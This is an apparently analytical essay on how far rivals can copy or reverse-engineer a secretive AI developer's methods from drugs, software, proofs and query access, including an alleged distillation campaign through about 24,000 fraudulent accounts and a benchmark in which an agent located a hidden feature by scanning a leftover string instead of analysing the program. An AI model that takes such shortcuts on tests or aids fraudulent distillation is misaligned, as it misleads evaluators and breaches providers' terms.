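Some products contain clues about where they came from. The best-established example is the impurity profile of a chemical. A synthesis leaves behind small amounts of starting materials, catalysts and by-products, and different routes leave different ones. Forensic chemists use these traces to work out how illegal laboratories made a batch of methamphetamine. A drug company could examine a competitor's pills in the same way, although thorough purification removes some of the evidence. Impurities can show how a drug was made but not how it was discovered, because the search took place in a computer or a different laboratory, perhaps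 years earlier, and left no trace in the pill.

Software can also contain leftovers that expose how it works, and sometimes how it was built. When Spence and colleagues were building a test of how well AI agents analyse executables, they accidentally left the internal name of a hidden feature in one program as readable text. An agent found the name by scanning for text, which let it locate the feature without having to understand the program.

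Machine-written text reveals more about how it was produced than a drug or a chip does. Language models overuse certain words and constructions, and some developers add a watermark by making the model slightly favour particular words, in a pattern that someone with the key can detect. Model-written code has a recognisable style too. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked models to write whole programs and found that they tended to put everything in one large file, with longer functions than human programmers write.

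Stylistic signs in a text can show that an AI wrote it, and perhaps which AI. This is of limited use to a competitor who already knows that the seller has a secret AI. Knowing which model wrote a proof doesn't reveal how to build the model, just as knowing which laboratory found a drug doesn't reveal how the laboratory works. The seller can also have someone rewrite the text before publication to remove these signs. The content may matter more than the style, because a proof or a commented program sets out some of the reasoning behind it, which others can use as training data.

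Molecules may also have a style. In *The Chemical Imitation Game*, Moro (2026) proposes asking an independent expert to tell AI-designed molecules from those of an experienced chemist with the same goal. He thinks AI would not yet fully pass, because chemists weigh many unspoken considerations, such as whether a molecule fits the wider research programme. But he says AI now routinely proposes reasonable molecules that can be made. If experts can still spot the difference, they can tell that a machine was involved, though the difference will probably fade as the machines improve.

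### Can a rival's AI work backwards?

One objection is that this assumes human investigators. Competitors will have powerful AI too, even if it is weaker than the owner's, and could use it to work back from a product to the process behind it. AI is already making progress on this in chemistry and software.

In chemistry, working out how to make a finished molecule is called retrosynthesis. A model proposes simpler molecules that could react to form it, and repeats the step until it reaches chemicals that a laboratory can buy. *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a specialised model on 262 complete drug syntheses from a medicinal chemistry journal. The model exactly reproduced 13 of them, or 5%. On individual steps, its top suggestion matched the published one 19.6% of the time, and one of its top ten did 64.6% of the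 time.

Zhang and colleagues found, however, that many of the other routes were chemically reasonable. Sometimes the model's suggestion may even be better than the original. Maziarz, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models*, showed nine chemists pairs of reactions without saying where they came from. From 599 such comparisons, they estimated that chemists would prefer the top suggestion of their model, RetroChimera, to the recorded reaction about 64% of the time. In *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026), experts preferred a newer model's suggestion to the recorded one in 94 of 131 comparisons (72%).

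This is very useful to a competitor who wants to make the drug, since any cheap and reliable route will do. It is much less useful for discovering what the seller does. A model that proposes better routes than the seller's is not reconstructing the seller's route, and a competitor who can't see the factory has no easy way to tell whether a proposed route is the one used there. The many-methods problem therefore also affects production, though less severely, because impurities can help to distinguish between routes.

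A route is also only part of a manufacturing process. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) treats predicting the route, the conditions (such as temperature, solvent and catalyst) and the yield as separate problems. RetroChimera, for example, did not predict solvents or other conditions. Competitors would still have to work out the conditions in the laboratory, although AI may help there too.

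Progress has been faster in software. Spence and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had experts spend over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs that no AI could have seen in training. The programs averaged about 17,000 lines of code. The experts made 262 versions, many with added protection against analysis, and set six tasks for each, such as working out a secret network protocol or decoding a private file format. Under standard conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all the tasks for 31.5% of the versions it attempted, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so for 26.9%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 99.2% of versions when it had four attempts at each and ran without a spending limit or cybersecurity safeguards.

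The comparison is not exact, and Astra still had trouble identifying which of its attempts was correct. But the result suggests that a company can no longer rely on an executable to hide how its software works, at least from a competitor with access to such a system. Protection against analysis also seems to be becoming less effective. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, while Astra's score mostly held, though each point cost about one and a half times as much.

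ProgramBench shows how far a model can reproduce a program's behaviour without recovering its original code. Yang and colleagues gave models a program's manual and an executable they could run but not read, and asked them to write a program that behaved the same way. The models could use any programming language or algorithm. None of the nine models in the May 2026 paper fully succeeded on any of the 200 programs. Later that month, Lieret (2026), one of the paper's lead researchers, reported in a post that GPT-5.5 had solved the same task at two different settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. The two programs had the same tested behaviour but different code, even though the same model wrote both.

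In chip design, the closest equivalent is reward learning, in which an AI studies experts' layouts and tries to infer their goals. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* argues that this suits chip placement better than imitating the experts' moves. If it works, a competitor could use it to learn what the owner's system optimizes for in a layout, such as short wires or room for later changes. That would be a useful clue about the system, but simulated annealing and AlphaChip can both optimize for the same goal, so knowing the goal would not reveal whether one of them or some other method produced the layout.

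In all of these cases, AI recovers what a product is or does, or finds a workable way to make it. It does not recover the method of discovery in any of them, and a more capable AI may not do much better. If two search methods were equally likely to produce a drug, the drug contains no information about which one did. A more capable AI could detect faint differences across many products, but it could identify the method only if that method were among its guesses.

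A rival's AI might come up with the right method anyway, because it is good at AI research. If so, it might have done just as well without the product.

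## Can rivals train their own AI on the published or sold results?

A rival can use distillation to copy some of what an AI can do without knowing how the AI works. The rival's own model is the student, and the stronger model is the teacher. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing faulty software:

1. The company writes a large set of prompts, each containing a faulty program, covering many programming languages and many kinds of fault.
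2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running each repaired program to see if it works.
4. It trains the student to give the teacher's answer to each prompt.
5. It tests the student, finds the faults that the student still misses, and writes more prompts about those.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The training in step 4 adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

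loss = −Σ ln P(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

P is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, and the sum runs over every token in the answer. A token the student gave a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave 90% adds only 0.1.

The company needs many pairs of prompts and answers because each pair shows only what the teacher does with one prompt. If a hidden function turns 2 into 4, it might double its input, square it or add 2. Seeing it turn 2 into 4 a thousand more times doesn't help, but seeing it turn 3 into 9 rules out doubling and adding 2. So the pairs also have to be varied. Learning theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions can't be learned from any practical number of questions. Distillation is easier because the student has usually learned a great deal from public text already and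 only has to get closer to the teacher.

### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

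The developers wanted other training material besides answers to copy. Anthropic says that distillers also use a model to write tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks for the student. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria so that the grades could serve as the reward. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

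These are Anthropic's allegations, and none of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published its report. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to them using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also claims that the rapid progress of such developers depends "in significant part" on American models, but it doesn't measure how much, and it made the claim while arguing for export controls on chips. The case is better evidence of how much data distillers want than of how much the data helped them.

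When an AI is used only in-house, a rival can't have it grade a student model's answers, explain its reasoning, or provide more examples of whatever the student does badly on. All the rival can get from the system is the results that the owner publishes or sells.

### When results come with their questions

Some results can be used for training as they are. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its three-dimensional structure, so a published prediction and its sequence already form a training example. A public database is usually described as holding around 200 million of these predictions. Developers of later protein models have trained on AlphaFold's predictions alongside the much smaller number of structures that laboratories have measured.

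The database contains so many proteins that a rival has little need to query the system. Published results can be nearly as good as query access if there are enough of them and they cover the questions the rival would have asked.

Google DeepMind tries to prevent rivals from training on the results of some of its newer systems through its terms of use. Researchers can request predictions for non-commercial work on the AlphaFold Server website. They may publish, share and adapt the output, but may not use it to train similar models for predicting the structures of biological molecules, according to the AlphaFold course from EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute. The request form for the weights of AlphaFold 3, the model behind the server, contains the same ban. Google DeepMind has a similar rule for AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic variants.

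These bans suggest the company thinks a rival could learn something useful from the outputs, although they may just be a legal precaution. They are also narrow. A biologist can publish a predicted structure in a paper, with a notice about the terms, and any developer can then read it and train on it without technical difficulty, though doing so may breach the terms.

A drug company doesn't publish anything like this. Outsiders can work out a drug's target, but they can't see which properties the owner set the search to favour, so they know only part of what the search was asked to find.

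### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematical proofs are more like AlphaFold's predictions, because a proof comes with the problem it solves. A proof also contains an argument for its answer, which a predicted structure doesn't. OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 is probably the best example so far of an owner publishing such results in bulk while keeping the system private.

OpenAI produced the 722 manuscripts with the same model it had credited a month earlier with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model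 about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. It also published abridged accounts of the model's reasoning, but for only ten of the families. These might show some of the failed attempts and changes of plan that a mathematician's finished proof usually leaves out.

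OpenAI also withheld other things a rival would want. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say which of the 4,000 problems the model had failed to solve. Reports differ on the prompts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* cites Scientific American as saying OpenAI did not publish them. But the blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line telling the model to produce a full solution even if the problem is "open". If that line is typical, the prompts probably contain little that a rival couldn't have written itself.

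The licence doesn't seem to prevent rivals from training on the results. International Business Times describes it as open-source but doesn't name it, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a licence. Open-source licences normally let anyone copy and adapt the material. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI released a smaller set of ten results in August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the October terms may be different.

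It is unclear whether anyone has trained a model on the October manuscripts. Developers seldom publish a full list of their training data, so a rival could train on the manuscripts without outsiders noticing. A rival may also do this unintentionally, since developers collect text from the internet in bulk. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models on unsolved mathematical problems, expects published solutions to end up in training data eventually and plans to correct its scores for this.

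### How reliable are the manuscripts?

A model trained on wrong proofs may learn to write them, so the manuscripts' value as training data depends partly on how many are correct. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

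At the time of the release, Hindustan Times counted Lean code for 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later put the share at about 42% of the main results. The share may have risen because OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs, or the two reports may have counted different things. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the same figure.

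Mathematicians have checked few of the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the thirty had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

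A correct Lean proof can be a bad example for a model learning to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean if a developer pairs it with the wrong text. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports Hansen's view that the code probably does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

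These problems wouldn't stop a rival from training on the results, since developers already train on internet text that contains many mistakes. A rival could start with the Lean-checked results and have its own AI look for errors in the others.

### How much is there to copy?

We can roughly compare how much information three kinds of material contain, assuming one company produces 50 drugs, which would be a remarkable output.

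Chemists often estimate that there are about 10⁶⁰ possible drug-sized molecules. Picking out one of them takes log₂(10⁶⁰), or about 200 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. We assume 15,000 tokens for a manuscript and 1,000 for an exchange with Claude. The last column converts these tokens to bits at an assumed rate of only 3 bits per token, because a reader with a good language model could have predicted much of the text.

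| Material | Calculation | Size | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 drug molecules | 50 × 200 bits | 10,000 bits | 10 thousand |
| 722 manuscripts | 722 × 15,000 tokens | 11 million tokens | 32 million |
| 16 million exchanges | 16 million × 1,000 tokens | 16 billion tokens | 48 billion |

The molecules would fit into about 1,250 bytes, less than a page of plain text. The exchanges contain nearly 1,500 times as many tokens as the manuscripts. The manuscript token count may be too low, since many manuscripts run to over 100 pages, according to Hindustan Times. If they averaged 60,000 tokens, they would total about 43 million, and the exchanges would still contain about 370 times as many.

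These totals limit what anyone can copy. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, and 10,000 bits is a tiny fraction of that. No method could recover such weights from 50 molecules or 722 manuscripts unless the rival already had nearly all of the information.

The useful information is probably much less than the total. A drug's 200 bits contain little information about the search, because many searches could have led to the same molecule. The manuscripts contain definitions and arguments that any mathematician would have used, and manuscripts in the same family overlap.

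### What a rival can rebuild

Distillation can work even though, by the same calculation, the 16 million exchanges come to only about 48 billion bits, or 0.6% of the hypothetical trillion-weight model. Distillers need a model that behaves like the teacher, not a copy of its weights, and theirs already has most of the necessary knowledge of language, programming and mathematics from public data. The calculation limits how much a rival can take from the results, but not what the rival can build from public data, its own ideas and its own compute.

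AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, is an extreme example. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It played against itself, learned from who won, and became stronger than the best chess programs of the time. The rules are short, and almost all the rest of AlphaZero's chess ability came from computation.

Lean can play a similar role in mathematics because it checks whether a proof is valid without help from a human or a stronger AI. A rival can have its model try millions of problems and reward it for each proof that Lean accepts. The rival's compute then limits how much training data it can produce, so the number of proofs OpenAI publishes matters less.

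Published proofs could still make this cheaper. If a problem is so hard that the rival's model never solves it, the model never gets a reward and learns nothing from trying. A rival that has the proof can give its model the first nine-tenths and ask for the rest, then give it less as it improves. It can also split each proof into lemmas, the smaller statements proved along the way. If the average manuscript contains 30 usable lemmas, 722 manuscripts supply about 21,700 smaller problems with proofs. Anthropic says distillers use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, so 21,700 would be a substantial set. But a rival could also get lemmas from the many proofs that human mathematicians have published.

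Rivals may not need the hidden model for all of these results. Thezvi quotes a user called Sauers, who claims that agents running on public models had solved some of the problems before the release. This is one person's claim, but if it is right, a competitor could have produced part of the collection by buying access to a public model.

In medicine, rivals would find it much harder to replace the owner's results with compute. They have no equivalent of Lean to check whether a molecule will help patients, and finding out takes years of trials. Each successful drug therefore reveals a fact that was very expensive to obtain, namely that its molecule works. A rival can add that fact to its training data, but 50 such facts are not much data for training a model, and many would concern different diseases.

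### What makes a result instructive?

Results teach a rival's model more when there are many of them, when they are varied, when they show the reasoning, and when the problem comes with the answer. The same four kinds of material differ greatly in these respects:

| Material | Number | Variety | Visible reasoning | Problem given with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Dozens at most | Low to moderate | None | Only in part |
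| AlphaFold's predictions | Around 200 million | High, within one task | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | 722, in 372 families | High, across mathematics | The proofs, plus ten summaries | Yes |
| Exchanges with Claude | 16 million | Whatever the distiller chooses | Some, when a prompt draws it out | Yes |

Rivals can train on results that contain no reasoning if there are enough of them, as there are with AlphaFold's predictions. The mathematics results come in only a few hundred families, so rivals need the reasoning as well. If OpenAI had published only "true" or "false" for each problem, a rival would have had a few hundred bits to train on.

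The owner can limit what rivals train on by publishing fewer results, leaving out the summaries or withholding a result altogether. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe particles and forces. But it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is published, rivals can train only on the claim that it exists, though that claim may still help them redirect their research.

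Withholding details is a disadvantage in mathematics, because mathematicians want to see the argument. An independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and compute cost behind each result. Constantin quotes its warning that proprietary models could create "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". Sutherland also wants the failures published, since open science requires them. If OpenAI agreed, outsiders would have better training data, including examples of what doesn't work. By contrast, patients don't ask how their medicine was found, and a regulator mainly needs evidence that it is safe and effective. An AI owner that sells drugs can therefore satisfy its customers while giving a rival's AI very little to learn from.

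## Does knowing that it worked help rivals catch up?

Even if a drug gives a rival's AI almost nothing to train on, it still proves that the approach can work. How much that knowledge helps depends on what was holding the rival back.

The best-known case is the atomic bomb. When the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, every other government learned that a fission bomb worked and that an aircraft could carry it. President Truman announced that day that the project had cost $2 billion. Nobody could tell from the bombing or the announcement how the Americans had separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium in the bomb, from ordinary uranium, or how they had made plutonium for the bomb they dropped on Nagasaki three days later.

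The news of Hiroshima did help people who already knew the physics. The British were holding ten German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recording them. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news. About a week later he gave the others a lecture on how the bomb probably worked. His estimate of the uranium it needed was far better than the one he had given on the first evening. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. But Heisenberg was still far from having a bomb, because he had no enriched uranium and no factory to make it.

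The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but that interval doesn't show how much it helped to know that a bomb could work. Soviet physicists were already working on a bomb before Hiroshima, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs had given them details of the American plutonium design. Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government also published the Smyth Report, an official history that left out the bomb's design but described the ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium that had worked.

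### Flyorov and the missing papers

Secrecy can itself reveal that something is going on. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery about fission that he had helped make in 1940. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

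Flyorov was right that American physicists had agreed to hold back their papers. The effect of his letter is harder to judge, because Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on the British bomb project since 1941.

He could draw his inference only because a steady flow of papers had stopped. AI companies already publish less, so one more unpublished method reveals little. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, design and training data, and gave competition as one reason. But rivals would probably notice if a company suddenly stopped selling access to its best models while buying more chips than ever.

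### What the news is worth

A simple model helps separate the value of knowing that something works from the value of knowing how. Suppose an invention has ten candidate approaches, each costing $1 billion to try. At most one works, all ten are equally promising, and a company that finds the right one earns $12 billion.

If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that one of them works, each has a 3% chance. The first trial is then worth 3% of $12 billion, or $0.36 billion, well below its cost. Each failure makes the remaining approaches slightly more promising, but even after nine failures the last trial is worth only about $0.49 billion. No trial is worth its cost, so the company doesn't start.

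Let p be the chance that one of the ten works. If one does, the company will try 5.5 of them on average before it succeeds, and if none does, it will pay for all ten. In billions of dollars, its expected profit from a full search is:

12p − [5.5p + 10(1 − p)] = 16.5p − 10

Now a rival shows that one of the ten works, but not which one, so p becomes 1. A hint that rules out five of them would cut the average number of trials to three.

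| What the company knows | Expected cost | Expected earnings | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30% chance that one of ten works | $8.65 billion | $3.6 billion | −$5.05 billion |
| One of ten works | $5.5 billion | $12 billion | $6.5 billion |
| One of a known five works | $3 billion | $12 billion | $9 billion |

In this example, the existence proof is worth $6.5 billion to the company, which would otherwise have done nothing, and the hint adds another $2.5 billion. But by the same formula, a search breaks even when p is about 61%, so a company that was already 80% confident would have been searching anyway, and the news wouldn't change what it does.

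The model assumes that the right approach is on the company's list, which favors the company. If the company learns that the invention is possible but sees only a 50% chance that one of its ten approaches is right, a search would still lose $1.75 billion on average. The prize may also be smaller for whoever comes second. If the rival's head start leaves only $5 billion, a search that costs $5.5 billion would lose money, but one that costs $3 billion would still be profitable.

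A drug on sale proves that the drug is possible, and by then a patent may prevent others from selling it. A competitor that wants the research capability itself needs evidence that a system able to find such drugs is possible, such as the long record of successes discussed earlier.

### Systems that rivals have matched

Several AI results have tested how quickly others can follow. They differ a good deal in what the first developer had disclosed.

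| First result | Disclosed about the method | Later result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 12 September 2024 | A general description, with samples of reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | About four months |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model, 19 July 2025 | A few remarks by researchers | Google DeepMind, 21 July 2025 | Two days |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model, 19 July 2025 | A few remarks by researchers | DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 November 2025 | About four months |
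| Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, 14 May 2025 | A paper explaining the method | OpenEvolve, May 2025 | Under three weeks |
| Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE, February 2026 | Almost nothing | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's o1 was a language model that reasoned at length before it answered. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from users, but it disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning and published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more thinking time. These disclosures ruled out some approaches but left others open. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes two that its researchers tried without success: rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through a tree of possible steps. They succeeded with a simpler method, rewarding the model mainly for correct final answers, which a program could check. R1 then scored 79.8% on a hard American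 mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for o1.

DeepSeek could learn from more than the fact that o1 worked, because anyone could pay to use o1, and OpenAI suspects DeepSeek of distillation. OpenAI's Olympiad model is a cleaner test of whether knowing that something worked helps rivals, because OpenAI didn't sell access to it. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the model's proofs, and its researchers said they had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and given the model more computation while it answered. After GPT-5 launched that August, AI Frontiers noted that the Olympiad model would stay unreleased for months.

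DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five of the six problems, though DeepSeek tested it after the contest. DeepSeek trained one model to judge whether proofs were rigorous and used its judgements to reward another model for writing rigorous proofs. So a competitor without access to OpenAI's system reached a similar score in four months, and it released the weights for others to use.

AlphaEvolve has a language model propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind kept the code secret but explained the method, and an independent developer soon published an open version, OpenEvolve, which nearly matched AlphaEvolve's result on a puzzle about packing 26 circles into a square. In September the Japanese company Sakana AI released another open system, which did at least as well after testing only about 150 programs. Because these developers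 had a published method to follow and could rent the language models they needed, their success is limited evidence of how well rivals can catch up when they know only that something worked.

Isomorphic's IsoDDE comes closer, because the company published little beyond test scores. It is unclear whether any open model has matched it, and it may remain so, since outsiders can't compare them on new problems. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic also withheld the code for its predecessor, AlphaFold 3, at first, but their May 2024 paper described the method in detail. By November, academics had released Boltz-1, an open model with similar accuracy. If IsoDDE takes much longer to match, the unpublished method is one likely reason, and private data may be another.

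### A false rumour about Navier–Stokes

The clearest evidence that news of success can redirect a competitor is the response to a false rumour. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard on 1 September 2026 that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Partly because of this, and partly because a new internal model was doing unusually well, they set AI agents to work on every open problem on the list.

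For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents then spent about 50 hours resolving an easier question, in which the fluid has no viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. A group of about 10,000 agents found a breakdown about 88 hours after the effort began.

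The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved a version of the easier question in which an outside force acts on the fluid, but not Navier–Stokes itself. So OpenAI was trying to match a result that the two hadn't achieved, and it achieved that result first. In the model, the rumour raised OpenAI's estimate of p, which can be enough to start a search even if the rumour is false.

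Buckmaster suspects that more than a rumour reached OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* reports his complaint that OpenAI took up the problem after word of his research spread and used the same unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), quotes him as saying that the pair had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer.

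OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule that out. A common source could also explain why the two teams took the same approach. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid whose strategy was quite unlike the usual ones.

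OpenAI's success may have encouraged its rivals in turn. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes. By then they could read OpenAI's whole proof, so their result doesn't show how much knowing that OpenAI had succeeded would have helped on its own.

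### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He said he had found it working with Claude. He did not specify the version in his announcement, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out, but Mills describes it as an unreleased "research" version.

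The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, far too much for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, certified it as correct after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which comes from Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
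- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

For the proof to be wrong, all of those checkers would need bugs that let the same mistake through. Alpöge also claims to have proved the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis, but the certificate covers only the classical one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not decided whether to give it to him. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

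A rival following Anthropic's publications would have had little warning. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 10 August 2026) described how an unreleased Claude had attempted the hypothesis and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. OpenAI's agents also failed after trying it briefly in September, when they worked on all the open Millennium problems. Both failures suggested that the problem was still out of reach, but within about three months of Anthropic's post it no longer was. Unlike news of a success, news of a failure goes out of date when systems improve this quickly.

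Nearly all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so they did not learn from the proof that it was true. They could learn something about the method from Alpöge's accompanying note. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he began with a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

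This is valuable to mathematicians, but a competing AI company gains little by proving the hypothesis again. It would like a system that can prove it, and it now knows that one exists, though the system may need a strong mathematician to direct it. Neither the code nor the note explains how Anthropic trained the system.

### Two refutations on one day

The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting on-off switches to satisfy a list of simple rules. The hypothesis is that, in the worst case, the time any algorithm needs to solve this problem grows exponentially with the number of switches. Hundreds of computer science studies rely on it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had refuted it, and Anthropic announced the same a few hours later.

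According to GeekWeek's Polish report *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic said that its model had reached an almost identical proof on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, called the coincidence a complete shock. If the dates are right, neither company could have learned from the other's announcement, because both had the proof ten days before the first announcement. But Anthropic gave its date only after OpenAI had published.

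Both companies say they checked their proofs in Lean. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, citing WIRED, reports that they also published versions in ordinary language. Outside confirmation has been slower than for the Riemann hypothesis. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported on 7 November that specialists had not yet given a verdict.

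### Were the rivals already on the way?

The refutations on 16 October suggest that rivals match a result quickly because the leading companies are doing much the same thing at much the same time, rather than because the first result leaked something. They train similar models on the same published research and try them on the same famous problems. Google DeepMind also can't have built its Olympiad system in the two days after OpenAI's announcement, and both companies had known the date of the contest long in advance.

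This may explain much of the o1 case too. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. On the day R1 was announced, another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model that it said matched o1. Both companies may have been responding to OpenAI, or both may already have been working toward such a system. In the model's terms, a company that already put the chance of success above 61% would have searched regardless of what OpenAI announced. The four-month gap between o1 and R1 is therefore almost useless as a measure of what leaked.

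Even when rivals are already on the same path, the news can change how much they spend or which problem they work on first, as the Navier–Stokes rumour did. In mathematics it can also change what people try to prove. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that belief in another conjecture, since overturned by an OpenAI model, had probably limited human progress. If mathematicians devote nine-tenths of their effort to proving a statement and a tenth to refuting it, the AI's owner could let them put ten times as much work into the refutation just by saying that the statement is false.

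To tell how much a signal helped a competitor, we would need to know what the competitor was doing before the signal arrived and what it changed afterwards. Companies rarely publish this, but OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes, and it says the rumour was one of the reasons it started. Navier–Stokes is therefore better evidence for the existence-proof argument than any of the faster or more famous matches, although OpenAI might have tried the problem soon anyway because it had a new model.

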